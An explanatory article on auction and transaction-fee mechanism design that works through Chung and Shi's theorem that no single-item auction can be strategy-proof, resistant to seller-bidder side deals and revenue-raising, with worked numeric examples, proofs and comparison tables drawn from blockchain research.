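# Why no single-item auction can be strategy-proof, proof against seller-bidder collusion, and profitable for the seller

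## What does it mean for an auction to be strategy-proof, collusion-proof and revenue-raising?

An auction is a set of rules that turns a list of bids into a winner and a price. Auction theory studies which rules work when everyone involved acts in their own interest, and most of it has dealt with the bidders. A bidder may offer less than the item is worth to them in the hope of paying less. An auction is *strategy-proof* if no bidder can ever gain by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them. The best-known example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

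The seller can also cheat, either by entering bids under invented names to push up the price or by privately agreeing with a bidder to change that bidder's bid and split the gain. In *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, Chung and Shi (2021) proved that if an auction is strategy-proof, and the seller and a single bidder can never jointly gain from a private agreement, then the seller's revenue is zero whatever the bids. If the supply is also finite, as with one item, and any number of bidders may take part, the only such auction is one that never sells anything.

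### Where the question arose

The problem came out of blockchains. A blockchain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum is a public ledger that a network of computers maintains together, adding transactions in batches called blocks. Block space is limited, so users compete for it by offering fees. Whoever assembles the next block (traditionally, the miner) chooses which transactions to include and collects fees from them. The miner is therefore an auctioneer, but an unusually untrustworthy one. Miners can add fake transactions that are indistinguishable from real ones, and they can make private deals with users they have never met, enforced by smart contracts, which are programs that the blockchain runs.

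Both networks began with first-price auctions, in which every included transaction pays its bid, so users had to guess what others would bid. By 2020 Ethereum's developers were debating a replacement, EIP-1559, in which each transaction pays a base fee and may add a tip for the miner. The protocol computes the base fee from earlier blocks and destroys it once paid. With a base fee of 100 and a tip of 4, the user pays 104 and the miner receives 4. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (Roughgarden, 2020) analysed the proposal, which Ethereum adopted in August 2021.

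In *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, Roughgarden (2021) set out three demands on an auction for space in a block. Users should have an obviously best bid, a miner acting alone should have no reason to depart from the rules, and miners and users should not be able to profit together from a deal outside the auction. EIP-1559 always meets the second and third demands, but users no longer have an obviously best bid when more of them are willing to pay the base fee than the block can hold. A variant with a fixed tip keeps bidding simple in those periods, but miners and users can then profit from a deal outside the auction. Roughgarden conjectured that no mechanism always meets all three demands.

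In *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024) counted 5,840 full blocks among the 256,595 that Ethereum produced between 1 January and 5 February 2024, about 2.3%. These are the blocks in which users really compete for space, and an auction of one item with several interested buyers is a small version of the same situation. Chung and Shi's theorem covers this case under a stricter notion of collusion than Roughgarden's. The conjecture as Roughgarden had framed it stayed open until 2024.

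### One item, several bidders

One item is for sale. Each bidder has a private value v, the most that the bidder would pay for it, and sends in one sealed bid b. From the full list of bids the rules determine

- x, each bidder's chance of winning, which is 0 or 1 unless the rules include a lottery, and which sums to at most 1 across bidders;
- p, each bidder's payment (the average payment, if there is a lottery);
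- μ, the seller's revenue.

A bidder's utility is v·x − p, so a bidder who loses and pays nothing has utility zero. The item may stay unsold. Gafni and Yaish (2024) study this one-item version in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*. The other papers let a block hold k transactions, and the one-item auction is the case k = 1.

Suppose three bidders, A, B and C, value the item at 10, 8 and 3 (the bids in an example of Roughgarden's). In a second-price auction with truthful bids, A wins and pays 8. A's utility is 2, B's and C's are zero, and the seller earns 8.

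In this model, the seller can leave out real bids and add *fake bids*, which have no demand behind them, but must accept the outcome the rules produce. This is the position of a miner on a blockchain, who decides which bids to enter but cannot tamper with the protocol's calculation of the winner, the price and the miner's share from those bids alone. A seller at an ordinary auction might have other ways to cheat, such as lying to the winner about the price.

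### Truthful bidding fixes the price

Hold everyone else's bids fixed, and write x(b) and p(b) for one bidder's chance of winning and payment at the bid b. The auction is strategy-proof if

v·x(v) − p(v) ≥ v·x(b) − p(b)

for every value v, every alternative bid b and every list of bids from the others. The left side is the utility from bidding honestly, and the right side is the utility from bidding b. Economists call the property dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC), and much of the blockchain literature calls it user incentive compatibility (UIC).

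The second-price auction is strategy-proof. A can do no better than bid 10, since any bid above 8 wins at a price of 8 and any bid below 8 loses the gain of 2. B could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 8 to B. The first-price auction is not strategy-proof because A's best bid depends on what B bids. If B bids three quarters of its value, which is 6, A's best bid is slightly more, say 6.01. If B's value were 10, B would bid 7.5 and A's best bid would be 7.51. Roughgarden uses these same figures to point out that even a bidder who knows the others' bidding habits must also know their values to choose a bid.

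Strategy-proofness has a strong consequence, which goes back to the economist Roger Myerson's work of 1981. Take a lower value z and a higher value z′. A bidder with value z must not gain by bidding z′, and a bidder with value z′ must not gain by bidding z. Writing out both conditions and rearranging them gives

z·(x(z′) − x(z)) ≤ p(z′) − p(z) ≤ z′·(x(z′) − x(z)).

Because z is smaller than z′, this can hold only if x(z′) is at least x(z). In other words, raising a bid never lowers the chance of winning. Now let z and z′ move close together. The two bounds merge, and a small rise in the chance of winning around the bid t has to cost the bidder t times that rise. Adding up these costs from a bid of zero, which pays nothing, to a bid of b gives the *payment identity*:

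p(b) = b·x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(t) dt.

Without a lottery, x jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold. For a winning bid b, the integral is then the distance from the threshold to b, so the winner pays the threshold, which is the lowest bid that would still have won. If A bids 10 against bids of 8 and 3 in an auction that sells to the highest bidder, the threshold is 8 and A pays 10 − (10 − 8) = 8.

The formula also applies to lotteries, in which a bid wins only with some probability. Suppose that A is the only bidder, and that a bid of b up to 10 wins with probability b/10. A bids 10, wins for certain and pays 10 − 5 = 5. A lone bidder with a value of 8 wins with probability 0.8 and pays 6.4 − 3.2 = 3.2 on average, or 4 when the bid wins. Any other payment schedule that charges nothing for a zero bid would give some bidder a reason to lie.

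So once a designer has decided who wins at each bid, strategy-proofness determines what the bidders pay but not who receives the money.

### A seller who adds or drops bids

An auction is *seller-proof* if the seller, acting alone, does best by entering the real bids and nothing else. Let R be the list of real bids, and let L be any list that the seller can make from R by deleting bids and adding fake ones. Let f(L) be the total that the rules charge to the fake bids, which comes out of the seller's own pocket. The condition is

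μ(R) ≥ μ(L) − f(L)

for every R and every L. The blockchain papers call this miner incentive compatibility (MIC, or MMIC when they stress that the miner looks no further than the current block).

The second-price auction fails this condition. With honest bids of 10, 8 and 3, A wins and the seller earns 8. If the seller adds a fake bid of 9, A still wins but pays 9. The fake bid loses, so it costs the seller nothing, and the condition would require 8 ≥ 9, which is false. In Roughgarden's version, a block has three places and every included transaction pays the lowest included bid. Honest bids of 10, 8 and 3 bring in 3 × 3 = 9. A miner who replaces the lowest bid with a fake bid of 8 collects 8 from each of the two remaining users, for a total of 16.

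The first-price auction passes this test. Its revenue is the highest bid, so the seller cannot raise it by deleting bids. A fake bid changes nothing if it loses, and if it wins, the seller pays itself and fails to sell the item. The first-price and second-price auctions therefore each fail the test that the other passes.

### Burned money and joint utility

The *burn* is the part of the bidders' payments that the seller does not receive, which equals the sum of all payments minus μ. A blockchain can destroy this money or send it elsewhere, for example to the miners of future blocks, and the choice makes no difference to incentives within a single auction. The burn does not enter a bidder's utility, because bidders care about the price they pay and not about where the money goes. But whenever a fake bid wins, the seller loses exactly the burned part.

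It also affects how much a seller and a bidder can share. A *side deal* is a binding agreement between them outside the auction, in which money changes hands. Their *joint utility* is the sum of their utilities, v·x − p + μ, less the cost of any fake bids. Payments between them cancel out. With one item and no lottery, joint utility is the bidder's value minus the burn if the colluding bidder wins, and the seller's revenue if someone else wins. In the honest second-price auction above, the seller and A have a joint utility of 2 + 8 = 10, and the seller and B have 0 + 8 = 8.

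Only the total matters, because the partners can divide it however they like. If a deviation raises it by 2, the seller can arrange a payment that leaves each partner better off by 1. If no deviation raises it, no deal can make one partner better off without making the other worse off.

An auction is *side-contract-proof against one bidder*, or 1-SCP, if honest play already maximises this total for the seller paired with any single bidder. Keep the other bids fixed, and suppose that the deal changes only the colluding bidder's bid, from v to b. Then the condition is

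v·x(v) − p(v) + μ(v) ≥ v·x(b) − p(b) + μ(b),

where μ(b) is the seller's revenue when that bidder bids b. The full definition also lets the seller drop and add bids as part of the deal, so the right side becomes the joint utility from any list that the pair can put together. The partner can be a likely winner or a certain loser.

Roughgarden gives an example of how burning payments can make collusion profitable. Take a first-price auction in which the protocol destroys half of every payment. Suppose A is the only bidder, values the item at 10 and bids truthfully. The protocol destroys 5 and the seller receives 5. A's utility is zero, so A and the seller's joint utility is 5. Now suppose A agrees with the seller to bid zero, still wins, and pays the seller 7.5 directly. The seller receives 2.5 more, A pays 2.5 less, and their joint utility is 10. The auction is not 1-SCP, because by colluding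 the pair keeps the 5 that the protocol would have destroyed.

Chung and Shi show that none of the three properties implies another. Some auctions have all three when nobody competes for the item. For example, an auction could offer the item only to A, at a fixed price of 5, and destroy the payment. A buys if the item's value to A, v, is at least 5. The seller and A together gain v − 5 from a sale, so they would want a sale in the same cases. But the seller earns nothing. The *trivial auction*, which never sells the item, also has all three properties, for any number of bidders.

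An auction counts as revenue-raising if μ is positive for at least one list of bids, even if the revenue is small or rare.

### What the model takes for granted

Values can be any non-negative number and come from no known probability distribution, so the inequalities above must hold for every combination of values, not just on average. In *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, Zhang, Park and Wu (2026) defend this strictness on the grounds that pending bids on blockchains are often public, and a cheat can wait to see them before acting.

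No bidder pays more than their bid, and losers pay nothing. A bidder who bids zero therefore pays zero, which the payment identity requires, and a seller who receives only zero bids earns no revenue.

The seller receives no more than the bidders pay, so no outsider subsidises the sale. Miners also collect a fixed reward of new coins for each block, but it is the same whichever bids they include, so it does not affect any comparison.

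In many markets, no court would uphold a secret agreement to rig an auction, so either party might walk away after the other has performed. Smart contracts make such side deals enforceable, which is the only reason it makes sense to add up the colluding parties' utilities.

The colluders know each other's values and see all the other bids. This makes collusion easier than in practice, where a bidder could lie to the seller about their value for the item to get a larger share of the proceeds, and the talks could fail.

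The definitions cover deals that include the seller, but not collusion among bidders alone. Chung and Shi justify this on practical grounds, since the large miners are well known and easy to find, while users come and go. The definitions also assume that a fake bid costs nothing if it loses, which Chung and Shi thought might be too lenient on cheating. On Bitcoin, a user cannot withdraw a transaction after broadcasting it, so a fake bid that loses in one block may win in a later one, where a different miner collects the fee.

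## How does a side deal defeat each familiar auction?

A, B and C again value the item at 10, 8 and 3, so A wins the second-price auction at a price of 8. If B raises its bid from 8 to 9.99 at the seller's request, A still wins but pays 9.99. The seller and B together receive an extra 1.99, which they can split however they like. All of it comes from A, whose gain falls from 2 to 0.01.

The seller could collude just as well with C, because any loser can set the price. Colluding with A would gain them nothing, because the seller and A already have 10 between them, the most anyone can get out of this item, and changing A's payment only moves money from one to the other.

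The seller can do the same alone with a fake bid and keep the whole 1.99, but working with B limits the loss if the bid lands above A's. With a fake bid, the seller would then win its own item and lose the 8 it would have earned. If B bids 11 instead, B wins and pays the seller 10 for an item worth 8 to B, so together they have 8, the same as under honest play. The seller in the model sees every bid and never misjudges, but a seller who had to guess would have a reason to prefer B to a fake bid.

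The second-price auction is still strategy-proof. A's truthful bid is the best reply to any fixed list of other bids, but a cheating seller changes the list in response to A's bid. If A expects the seller always to plant a bid just under the highest one, A is in effect paying its own bid and should bid less than 10.

The damage grows with the number of items, because every winner pays the inflated price. *Transaction Fee Mining and Mechanism Design* (2023) gives an example with bids of 10, 9, 8 and 3, in which the top three bidders win and each pay the fourth-highest bid. If the fourth bidder agrees to raise its bid from 3 to 7, revenue rises from 9 to 21.

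With several items, the seller and a bidder can gain together even if the bidder wins at a loss. Chung and Shi show this for the monopolistic price auction, which Lavi, Sattath and Zohar proposed for Bitcoin. The seller chooses how many of the top bids to accept, and each winner pays the lowest accepted bid. With bids of 10 and 6, the seller accepts both and earns 12. Fake bids do not help the seller here. But if the lower bidder agrees to bid 10, the seller earns 20 while the bidder pays 10 for something worth 6, a loss of 4. Together they have 16 instead of 12.

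### Paying your own bid

In a first-price auction with truthful bids, A wins and pays 10. The seller has 10, and A, B and C have nothing.

The seller and B can't gain from a side deal. If B wins, B's payment goes to the seller, so whatever the price, the pair is left with the item's value to B, which is 8. If A wins, as happens under honest play, the pair has A's bid of 10. The seller and A also have 10 under honest play, and could get at most 8 by selling to someone else. The same reasoning applies to a group of any size that includes the seller. The group ends up with either the value of its own winning member or the bid of an outside winner, and selling to the highest bidder gives the group the larger of the two.

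In the first-price auction, A can bid 8.01 instead of 10, still win, and gain 1.99, the same amount that the seller and B took from A in the second-price auction. The second-price rules give A the gap of 2 between A's value and B's, so the seller has a reason to cheat, while the first-price rules give that gap to the seller, so A has a reason to bid less.

In a first-price auction, a bidder does best by bidding less than their value, and how much less depends on the other bidders. In *Dynamic Posted-Price Mechanisms for the Blockchain Transaction Fee Market* (2021), Ferreira, Moroz and colleagues point out that the first-price auction has no ex post Nash equilibrium, which is a set of bidding strategies that no bidder would regret after learning everyone else's value. Truthful bidding is such an equilibrium in the second-price auction.

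A first-price auction is also proof against side deals only when bidders bid their values, which they have good reason not to do. Suppose all three bid three quarters of their values, so the bids are 7.5, 6 and 2.25. A wins and the seller earns 7.5. The seller could instead drop A's bid and sell to B, who values the item at 8. The seller and B would then have 8 to share, a joint gain of 0.5. B could have won without the seller's help by bidding 7.51, so the deal only corrects for B bidding too low. Still, being proof against side deals is a weaker guarantee for a first-price auction than for one in which people actually bid their values.

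An auction can also be proof against side deals and still let the seller cheat alone. Chung and Shi's example is the "first-price-or-free" auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, except that a lone bidder pays nothing. If A is the only bidder, A gets the item free, and A and the seller have a joint utility of 10, which no deal can raise. But the seller can enter a fake bid of 1, and A then pays the seller 10, which leaves their joint utility unchanged.

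### A fixed price and a rebate

Now suppose the seller posts a price of 5 before seeing any bids and keeps the money. Anyone who bids at least 5 is willing to buy. If several people are willing, the rules choose one without regard to the size of the bids, say the first to arrive, and that person pays 5. This is strategy-proof because bidders can only accept or refuse a price that their bids do not affect. It would not be strategy-proof if the item went to the highest bidder at a price of 5, because B could then bid 11, beat A and still pay only 5.

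The posted price is also seller-proof. A fake bid cannot change the price, and if it wins, the seller pays itself 5 and gives up a sale.

Suppose C is the only bidder and values the item at 3. C declines to bid 5, so nobody gains anything. The seller can instead ask C to bid 5 and privately return, say, 3.5 of it. C then pays 1.5 net, so C and the seller gain 1.5 each, which together is the item's whole value to C. The same deal works for any lone bidder whose value is between 0 and 5. The sale leaves both parties better off and harms nobody, but it makes the real price whatever the seller will accept in private. A bidder with a value of 10 then has a reason to claim a lower one.

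Besides offering a rebate, the seller can leave out a rival's bid. If A and B both turn up and A is first, A buys at 5 and gains 5, the seller gets 5, and B gets nothing, so the seller and B have 5 between them. If the seller instead leaves out A's bid, B buys at 5 and gains 3, which raises the seller and B's total to 8. If B arrives first, the seller and A can make the same switch for a joint gain of 5. Choosing the winner by lottery shrinks these gains but doesn't remove them. Each bidder has an even chance of winning, so dropping the rival's bid is worth 1.5 to B on average and 2.5 to A.

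The seller earns 5 whoever buys, so even the smallest payment from the passed-over bidder makes it worthwhile for the seller to sell to that bidder instead.

For blockchains, Ferreira and colleagues propose a posted price that the protocol adjusts from block to block. Chung and Shi note that, within any one block, the price is fixed and the miner keeps the payment, so the rebate deal defeats this mechanism.

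### Burning the price

If the protocol destroys the 5, the rebate deal no longer benefits C and the seller. If C bought the item, they would lose 2 between them (3 − 5 = −2), so they are better off without a sale.

Burning only part of the price does not prevent the rebate deal. Suppose the price is 5 and the protocol burns 2 of it. A sale to C leaves the pair with 3 − 2 = 1, so the deal is profitable again. The seller and a lone bidder want a sale whenever the bidder's value exceeds the burn, but the rules allow one only when that value reaches the price. The two conditions match only if the burn equals the price. Roughgarden makes the same point about first-price auctions with a reserve (a minimum price). Adding a reserve that the seller keeps leads to rebates, and burning fees without a reserve leads buyers to pay the seller privately. A first-price auction that burns exactly its reserve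 avoids both problems, which is roughly how EIP-1559 works.

With a single item, however, burning the posted price still doesn't stop the switching deal. Suppose the price is 5, A values the item at 10, B values it at 8, and A arrives first. A buys the item and gains 5, the protocol burns the payment, and the seller and B get nothing. If the seller drops A's bid, B buys instead and gains 3, which B can share with the seller. Burning the payment removes the seller's temptation to sell to people who value the item at less than 5, but people who value it at more still compete for it. If there were enough items for everyone willing to pay, nobody would be passed over and the deal would disappear.

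Chung and colleagues show the switching deal in its simplest form with an auction that gives the item to the highest bidder for free. A, who values the item at 10, wins it, and the seller earns nothing. If the seller and B agree to drop A's bid, B wins instead, and the two have 8 between them rather than zero. They gain from the switch even though the four parties' total falls from 10 to 8, because B values the item less than A does.

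### A second-price auction with a burned reserve

A natural repair is to let competition set the price, so that the winner always pays at least as much as the passed-over bidder would. In a second-price auction with a reserve of 5, the highest bidder wins if its bid is at least 5, and pays the larger of 5 and the second-highest bid. The protocol burns 5 and the seller keeps the rest. Gafni and Yaish study this format for an arbitrary reserve.

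With truthful bids, A wins and pays 8, of which the protocol burns 5 and the seller receives 3. A gains 2. This outcome is the baseline for the three deals.

- **Rebate.** If C is the only bidder, a sale would again leave C and the seller with 3 − 5 = −2. The deal does not pay.
- **Switch.** Honest play gives the seller and B 3 between them. If they drop A's bid, B pays 5, all of which the protocol burns, and gains 3. The seller gets nothing, so the pair has 3 again and the deal only breaks even.
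- **Higher price.** If B bids 9.99, A pays 9.99 and the seller receives 4.99. The seller and B gain 1.99 between them, as they did in the plain second-price auction. The seller can do the same alone with a fake bid.

The posted price has the opposite pattern. A losing bid cannot raise it, but the seller can profit by switching buyers. The two defences therefore conflict. Switching is unprofitable only if the price A pays rises with B's value and the seller receives the increase. But then the seller earns more when B bids higher.

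If the whole second price is burned, the seller gains nothing when B raises its bid, but the seller also loses nothing by dropping A. The seller and B can then drop both A and C, so that B is the only bidder and pays nothing. Together they have 8 instead of zero.

A reserve price that the seller keeps is more vulnerable to side deals than one that is burned. In a second-price auction with an ordinary reserve of 5, the seller can give C a rebate when C is the only bidder and can also use a fake bid to raise A's price.

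### Any two of the three goals

The table gives the verdict on each format. The revenue column assumes truthful bids of 10, 8 and 3.

| Auction | Strategy-proof | Seller-proof | 1-SCP | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | yes | no | no | 8 |
| Second-price, reserve of 5 burned | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Second-price, whole payment burned | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| First-price | no | yes | yes | 10 |
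| First-price-or-free | no | no | yes | 10 |
| Posted price of 5, seller keeps it | yes | yes | no | 5 |
| Posted price of 5, all burned | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| Never sell | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

The three goals are strategy-proofness, resistance to side deals and revenue. The first-price auction has the last two but is not strategy-proof. Its revenue of 10 is an upper limit, since real bidders would bid less than their values, but the seller still earns something. The second-price auction is strategy-proof and raises revenue, but a side deal defeats it. Never selling is strategy-proof and leaves nothing to make a deal about, but it earns nothing. Each pair of goals is therefore attainable, but no row of the table has all three.

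The posted price that the seller keeps is strategy-proof, earns 5, and gives the seller no way to cheat alone. It fails only because the seller can make a side deal with a bidder, so the obstacle is collusion rather than cheating by the seller alone. Chung and Shi's theorem extends the pattern from these eight formats to every possible set of rules.

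## Why must the seller's revenue be zero, and why can the item then not be sold?

In a strategy-proof auction, a bidder who lies slightly about their value loses almost nothing. Suppose a bidder values the item at 7.99 but would have to bid 8 to win it. Bidding 8 wins the item at a price of 8, a loss of 0.01. A bidder who replaces one losing bid with another loses nothing. So if the seller earns more after a small lie, the seller's gain can exceed the bidder's loss, and the two can split the difference. Chung and Shi use this to prove that revenue cannot depend on any bid. Revenue must then always equal what the seller earns when every bid is zero, which is zero.

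They prove this first for auctions without a lottery, where it takes three steps.

### Revenue stays the same while the bidder keeps winning or keeps losing

If the other bids are fixed, a bidder pays the same amount at any two bids b and b′ that both lose or both win. By the payment identity, a losing bidder pays nothing and a winning bidder pays the threshold.

If the seller earns more at b′ than at b, a bidder whose true value is b can bid b′ instead. This changes nothing for the bidder, but the seller gains μ(b′) − μ(b). The pair is better off, so the auction is not 1-SCP. If the seller earns more at b, the same argument applies to a bidder whose true value is b′. Revenue must therefore be equal at the two bids.

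So as one bid rises from zero, revenue can take at most two values, μ_L when the bid loses and μ_W when it wins.

The second-price auction fails here because B can raise the seller's revenue by replacing one losing bid with another. In a first-price auction, changing the winning bid also changes revenue, but it changes the winner's payment by the same amount, so the seller and winner gain nothing together. Strategy-proofness rules out a payment that depends on the winner's own bid.

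### Revenue cannot jump at the threshold

Let θ be the threshold, and suppose that μ_W is higher than μ_L by some amount Δ. Take a bidder whose value is θ − ε, where ε is smaller than Δ. This bidder loses by bidding truthfully, so the pair has μ_L. If the bidder bids high enough to win, the bidder pays θ for something worth θ − ε and so loses ε, while the seller gains Δ. The pair gains Δ − ε, which is positive. (If the threshold is zero, so that any positive bid wins, a bidder with a value of zero can play this part at no cost.)

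A drop in revenue at the threshold also allows collusion. Suppose μ_L is higher than μ_W by Δ, and take a bidder whose value is θ + ε. If the bidder bids honestly, they win and gain ε. If they deliberately lose, they give up ε and the seller gains Δ.

The previous step does not rule out a posted price of 5 that the seller keeps, because revenue is 0 at every losing bid and 5 at every winning one. But revenue jumps by 5 at the threshold, so a deal is profitable for any ε below 5. This is why the rebate worked for a lone bidder with any value between 0 and 5, and why burning only part of the price did not stop it.

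### Lowering the bids one at a time

Revenue therefore does not depend on any one bidder's bid, given the others. If A, B and C bid 10, 8 and 3, we can lower their bids to zero one at a time without changing revenue. The seller earns nothing when all bids are zero, so revenue was also zero at the original bids. The same argument works for any number of bidders.

An auction that does raise revenue has to lose it somewhere on the way down, and there is a profitable deal wherever that happens.

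| Bids | Second-price | Posted price of 5, seller keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 0, 8, 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second-price auction, A's bid sets the price B pays once it drops below B's bid, so revenue falls from 8 to 3 as A's bid keeps dropping. If A valued the item at 4, A could bid 7.99 and still lose, raising revenue from 4 to 7.99. With the posted price, revenue falls when B's bid drops below 5, because no willing buyer is left. If B valued the item at 4, B could bid 5 and take a rebate from the seller.

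### Auctions with a lottery

If the rules include a lottery, a bidder's chance of winning may rise gradually, so there may be no threshold to examine. Chung and Shi's general proof treats the seller and the bidder as if they were one bidder. From here on, p and μ are averages over the lottery. The pair's joint utility is

v·x(b) − p(b) + μ(b) = v·x(b) − π(b), where π(b) = p(b) − μ(b).

This is the utility of a bidder who has the value v, wins with chance x(b) and pays π(b). The auction is 1-SCP only if this imaginary bidder does best by bidding v:

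v·x(v) − π(v) ≥ v·x(b) − π(b).

That is the condition for strategy-proofness with π in place of p, so Myerson's argument applies to π as well. For any two bids z < z′,

z·(x(z′) − x(z)) ≤ π(z′) − π(z) ≤ z′·(x(z′) − x(z)).

Adding up small steps from a bid of zero to a bid of b, as before, gives

π(b) − π(0) = b·x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(t) dt.

The right side equals p(b), because the real bidder's payment must also satisfy the payment identity. On the left side, a bidder who bids zero pays nothing, so π(0) = −μ(0). The equation becomes p(b) − μ(b) + μ(0) = p(b), so μ(b) = μ(0). Revenue therefore does not depend on this bidder's bid, and lowering the bids to zero one at a time again shows that it is zero.

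The payment identity fixes how the pair's payment changes with the bid but not where it starts, so it does not by itself prove that μ = 0. Chung and Shi present a shorter argument as intuition and describe it as "slightly incorrect". In that argument, the pair and the bidder must both obey the payment identity, so they must pay the same amount, which gives π = p and μ = 0. This assumes that the payment at a bid of zero is zero. The pair's payment there is −μ(0), which may not be zero because the seller may still be earning money from the other bidders. The proof therefore still has to lower the other bids.

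The same result follows without calculus. When the bid rises from z to z′, the increases in p and π both lie between z·(x(z′) − x(z)) and z′·(x(z′) − x(z)). The change in revenue is the difference between these two increases, so its size is at most (z′ − z)·(x(z′) − x(z)). If we divide the range from 0 to 10 into 1,000 steps of 0.01, the changes in revenue add up to at most 0.01 times the total rise in the chance of winning, which is at most 1. So revenue at a bid of 10 is within 0.01 of revenue at a bid of 0. Smaller steps make this bound as small as we like, so the two revenues must be equal.

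An anonymous reviewer suggested a quicker argument to Chung and Shi for the case where utility and revenue vary smoothly with the bid. A truthful bid maximises the bidder's utility, so the slope of that utility is zero at that bid. If the auction is 1-SCP, the slope of the seller and bidder's joint utility is zero there too. Revenue is the joint utility minus the bidder's utility, so its slope is also zero, and this holds at every value. Chung and Shi's own proof does not need smoothness.

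In the earlier lottery, a lone bidder who bids b, up to 10, wins with probability b/10 and pays b²/20 on average. Suppose the protocol burns nine tenths of the payment and the seller keeps the rest. A bidder who values the item at 8 and bids truthfully has a utility of 3.2, and the seller earns 0.32. If the bidder bids 8.89 instead, the bidder loses about 0.04 and the seller gains about 0.075, so the pair is better off. In general, if the seller keeps a share s of the payment, a bidder with value v maximizes the pair's total by bidding v/(1 − s), as long as that is no more than 10. This bid equals v only when s is zero.

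### Every payment must be burned

The theorem allows bidders to pay only if none of the money reaches the seller. If the rules do not allow burning money, bidders cannot pay anything. By the payment identity, a payment of zero at every bid b means that b·x(b) equals the integral of x from 0 to b. Since x, the chance of winning, never falls as the bid rises, this is possible only if x is the same at every positive bid. The seller can then only give the item away, without using the size of the bids to decide who gets it.

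All of this holds for any number of items. It matters for Ethereum because EIP-1559 has all three properties when the block has room for everyone willing to pay the base fee. Chung and Shi's theorem shows that it could not have them if the miner kept any part of that fee.

### Why the item stays unsold

Burning every payment can make an auction both strategy-proof and collusion-proof when there are enough items for everyone, but when there is only one item, a bidder may have to go without, and that bidder can collude with the seller.

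Take an auction without a lottery that is strategy-proof and 1-SCP, and so earns the seller nothing. Suppose that on some list of bids, L, it sells the item, say to a person who bids 5. Now add two bidders to L, D and E, who each value the item at 6. Since there is only one item, at least one of them, say E, doesn't get it. If everyone bids honestly, E and the seller together gain nothing.

The seller then proposes a deal. E bids 5, and the seller enters that bid in place of the original bid of 5, keeps the rest of L, and leaves out D and the person who really bid 5. The auction's input is the same list of numbers as before, and its rules treat all bidders alike, so E wins. E pays at most 5 for something worth 6 and gains at least 1. The seller earns zero either way, so the pair gains overall. This contradicts 1-SCP, so the auction can never sell the item.

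In a second-price auction that burns the whole payment, for example, a bidder who bids 5 against a bid of 2 wins and pays 2. If D and E, who each value the item at 6, also bid, one of them wins and pays 6. If D wins, E gets nothing. But if the seller enters only a bid of 5 for E and the bid of 2, E wins, pays 2 and gains 4.

E doesn't need to lie. Raising a bid never lowers the chance of winning, so E would also win with a truthful bid of 6 in the same place on the list, and would pay the same threshold. The deal only requires the seller to ignore two other bids.

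Zhang and colleagues use the same swap in one of their proofs. They replace the lowest bid that has any chance of winning with an equal bid from a left-out bidder. The seller's revenue stays the same, and the left-out bidder gains.

With a lottery, the proof needs more newcomers. Suppose a bid of 5 on some list L wins with probability q. Add n newcomers who each value the item at 6. Their chances of winning add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a chance of at most 1/n and an expected utility of at most 6/n. If the seller puts that person in the place of the bidder who bid 5 on L, and ignores everyone else, the person wins with probability q. They pay at most 5 on average when they win, so their expected utility is at least q. This is more than they get from honest play whenever n is larger than 6/q. If q is 0.1, 61 newcomers are enough. Fewer are needed if they value the item more.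 If each valued it at 1,000, eleven would be enough, because honest play would give at least one of them at most 1,000/11, or about 91, and the deal would give that person at least 995 × 0.1 = 99.5.

Because the number of bidders has no upper limit, no positive q is safe. With a limit, a lottery could work. Suppose at most ten people could bid, with one bid each. The rules could give each of them a separate one-in-ten chance to buy the item at 5 and burn the payment. Leaving out a rival would not improve anyone else's chances, so the seller would have nothing to offer a colluding bidder. The item would sometimes sell, though with only one or two bidders it would usually go to nobody. As the limit rises, each person's chance has to shrink towards zero.

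### What each assumption contributes

The two proofs rely on different powers of the seller. The proof that nothing is sold starts from the zero-revenue result, so it needs all of that result's assumptions and some of its own.

| Assumption | Used for zero revenue? | Used for no sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy | yes | yes |
| No deal with a single bidder can pay | yes | yes |
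| A bidder may have any non-negative value | yes | yes |
| The seller receives only what bidders pay | yes | yes |
| The seller can ignore bids | no | yes |
| The rules treat all bidders alike | no | yes |
| There may be more willing buyers than items | no | yes |
| The seller can add fake bids | no | no |
| The auction is seller-proof | no | no |

In the proof of zero revenue, the bidder submits a false bid, while the seller follows the rules and only collects the money and shares it. Revenue would therefore still be zero if a trusted computer collected every bid, refused to drop any and calculated the result. *A Small Collusion is All You Need* (2025) defines side deals separately for a passive and an active seller. Side deals with a passive seller are enough to force revenue to zero, but the proof that nothing is sold relies on an active one.

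Suppose the seller cannot drop bids, and the protocol burns every payment. The seller then always earns zero, so the seller and a bidder together have exactly what the bidder has alone. If the bidder cannot gain by lying alone, the two cannot gain by lying together. So every strategy-proof auction that burns all payments is proof against deals with a passive seller. One example is the second-price auction with the whole payment burned, which always sells to the highest bidder. It failed in the earlier comparison only because the seller could leave out A's and C's bids. Preventing the seller from ignoring bids would therefore make it possible to sell the item, but would not bring in any revenue.

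Seller-proofness plays no part in either proof, so the conflict would remain even if the seller never cheated alone.

The proofs also depend on being free to choose the bidder's value. The jump argument needs a bidder who values the item at slightly less than the threshold. If every possible value were a multiple of 5, no bidder could have a value strictly between 0 and 5, and the jump argument would not rule out a posted price of 5 that the seller keeps.

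The swap requires equal treatment because E must be able to take another person's place. E cannot do this when the offer is made to A alone, so it remains possible to sell to a named bidder and burn the payment. Chung and Shi build equal treatment into their model by requiring that two bidders who exchange their bids and their places on the list also exchange outcomes.

The results do not require identical items. Chung and Shi point out that the same results hold when transactions take up different amounts of space and when users care about their position in the block.

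### The same conflict in NFT auctions

Around the same time, Milionis, Hirsch and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result for a seller with less control. *A Framework for Single-Item NFT Auction Mechanism Design* studies sales of NFTs (non-fungible tokens), which are unique items recorded on a blockchain, such as the title to a digital picture. A smart contract collects the bids, chooses the winner and calculates the payments. The seller can enter fake bids but cannot ignore real ones. The contract may also remove part of a payment, so that neither the seller nor any bidder gets it.

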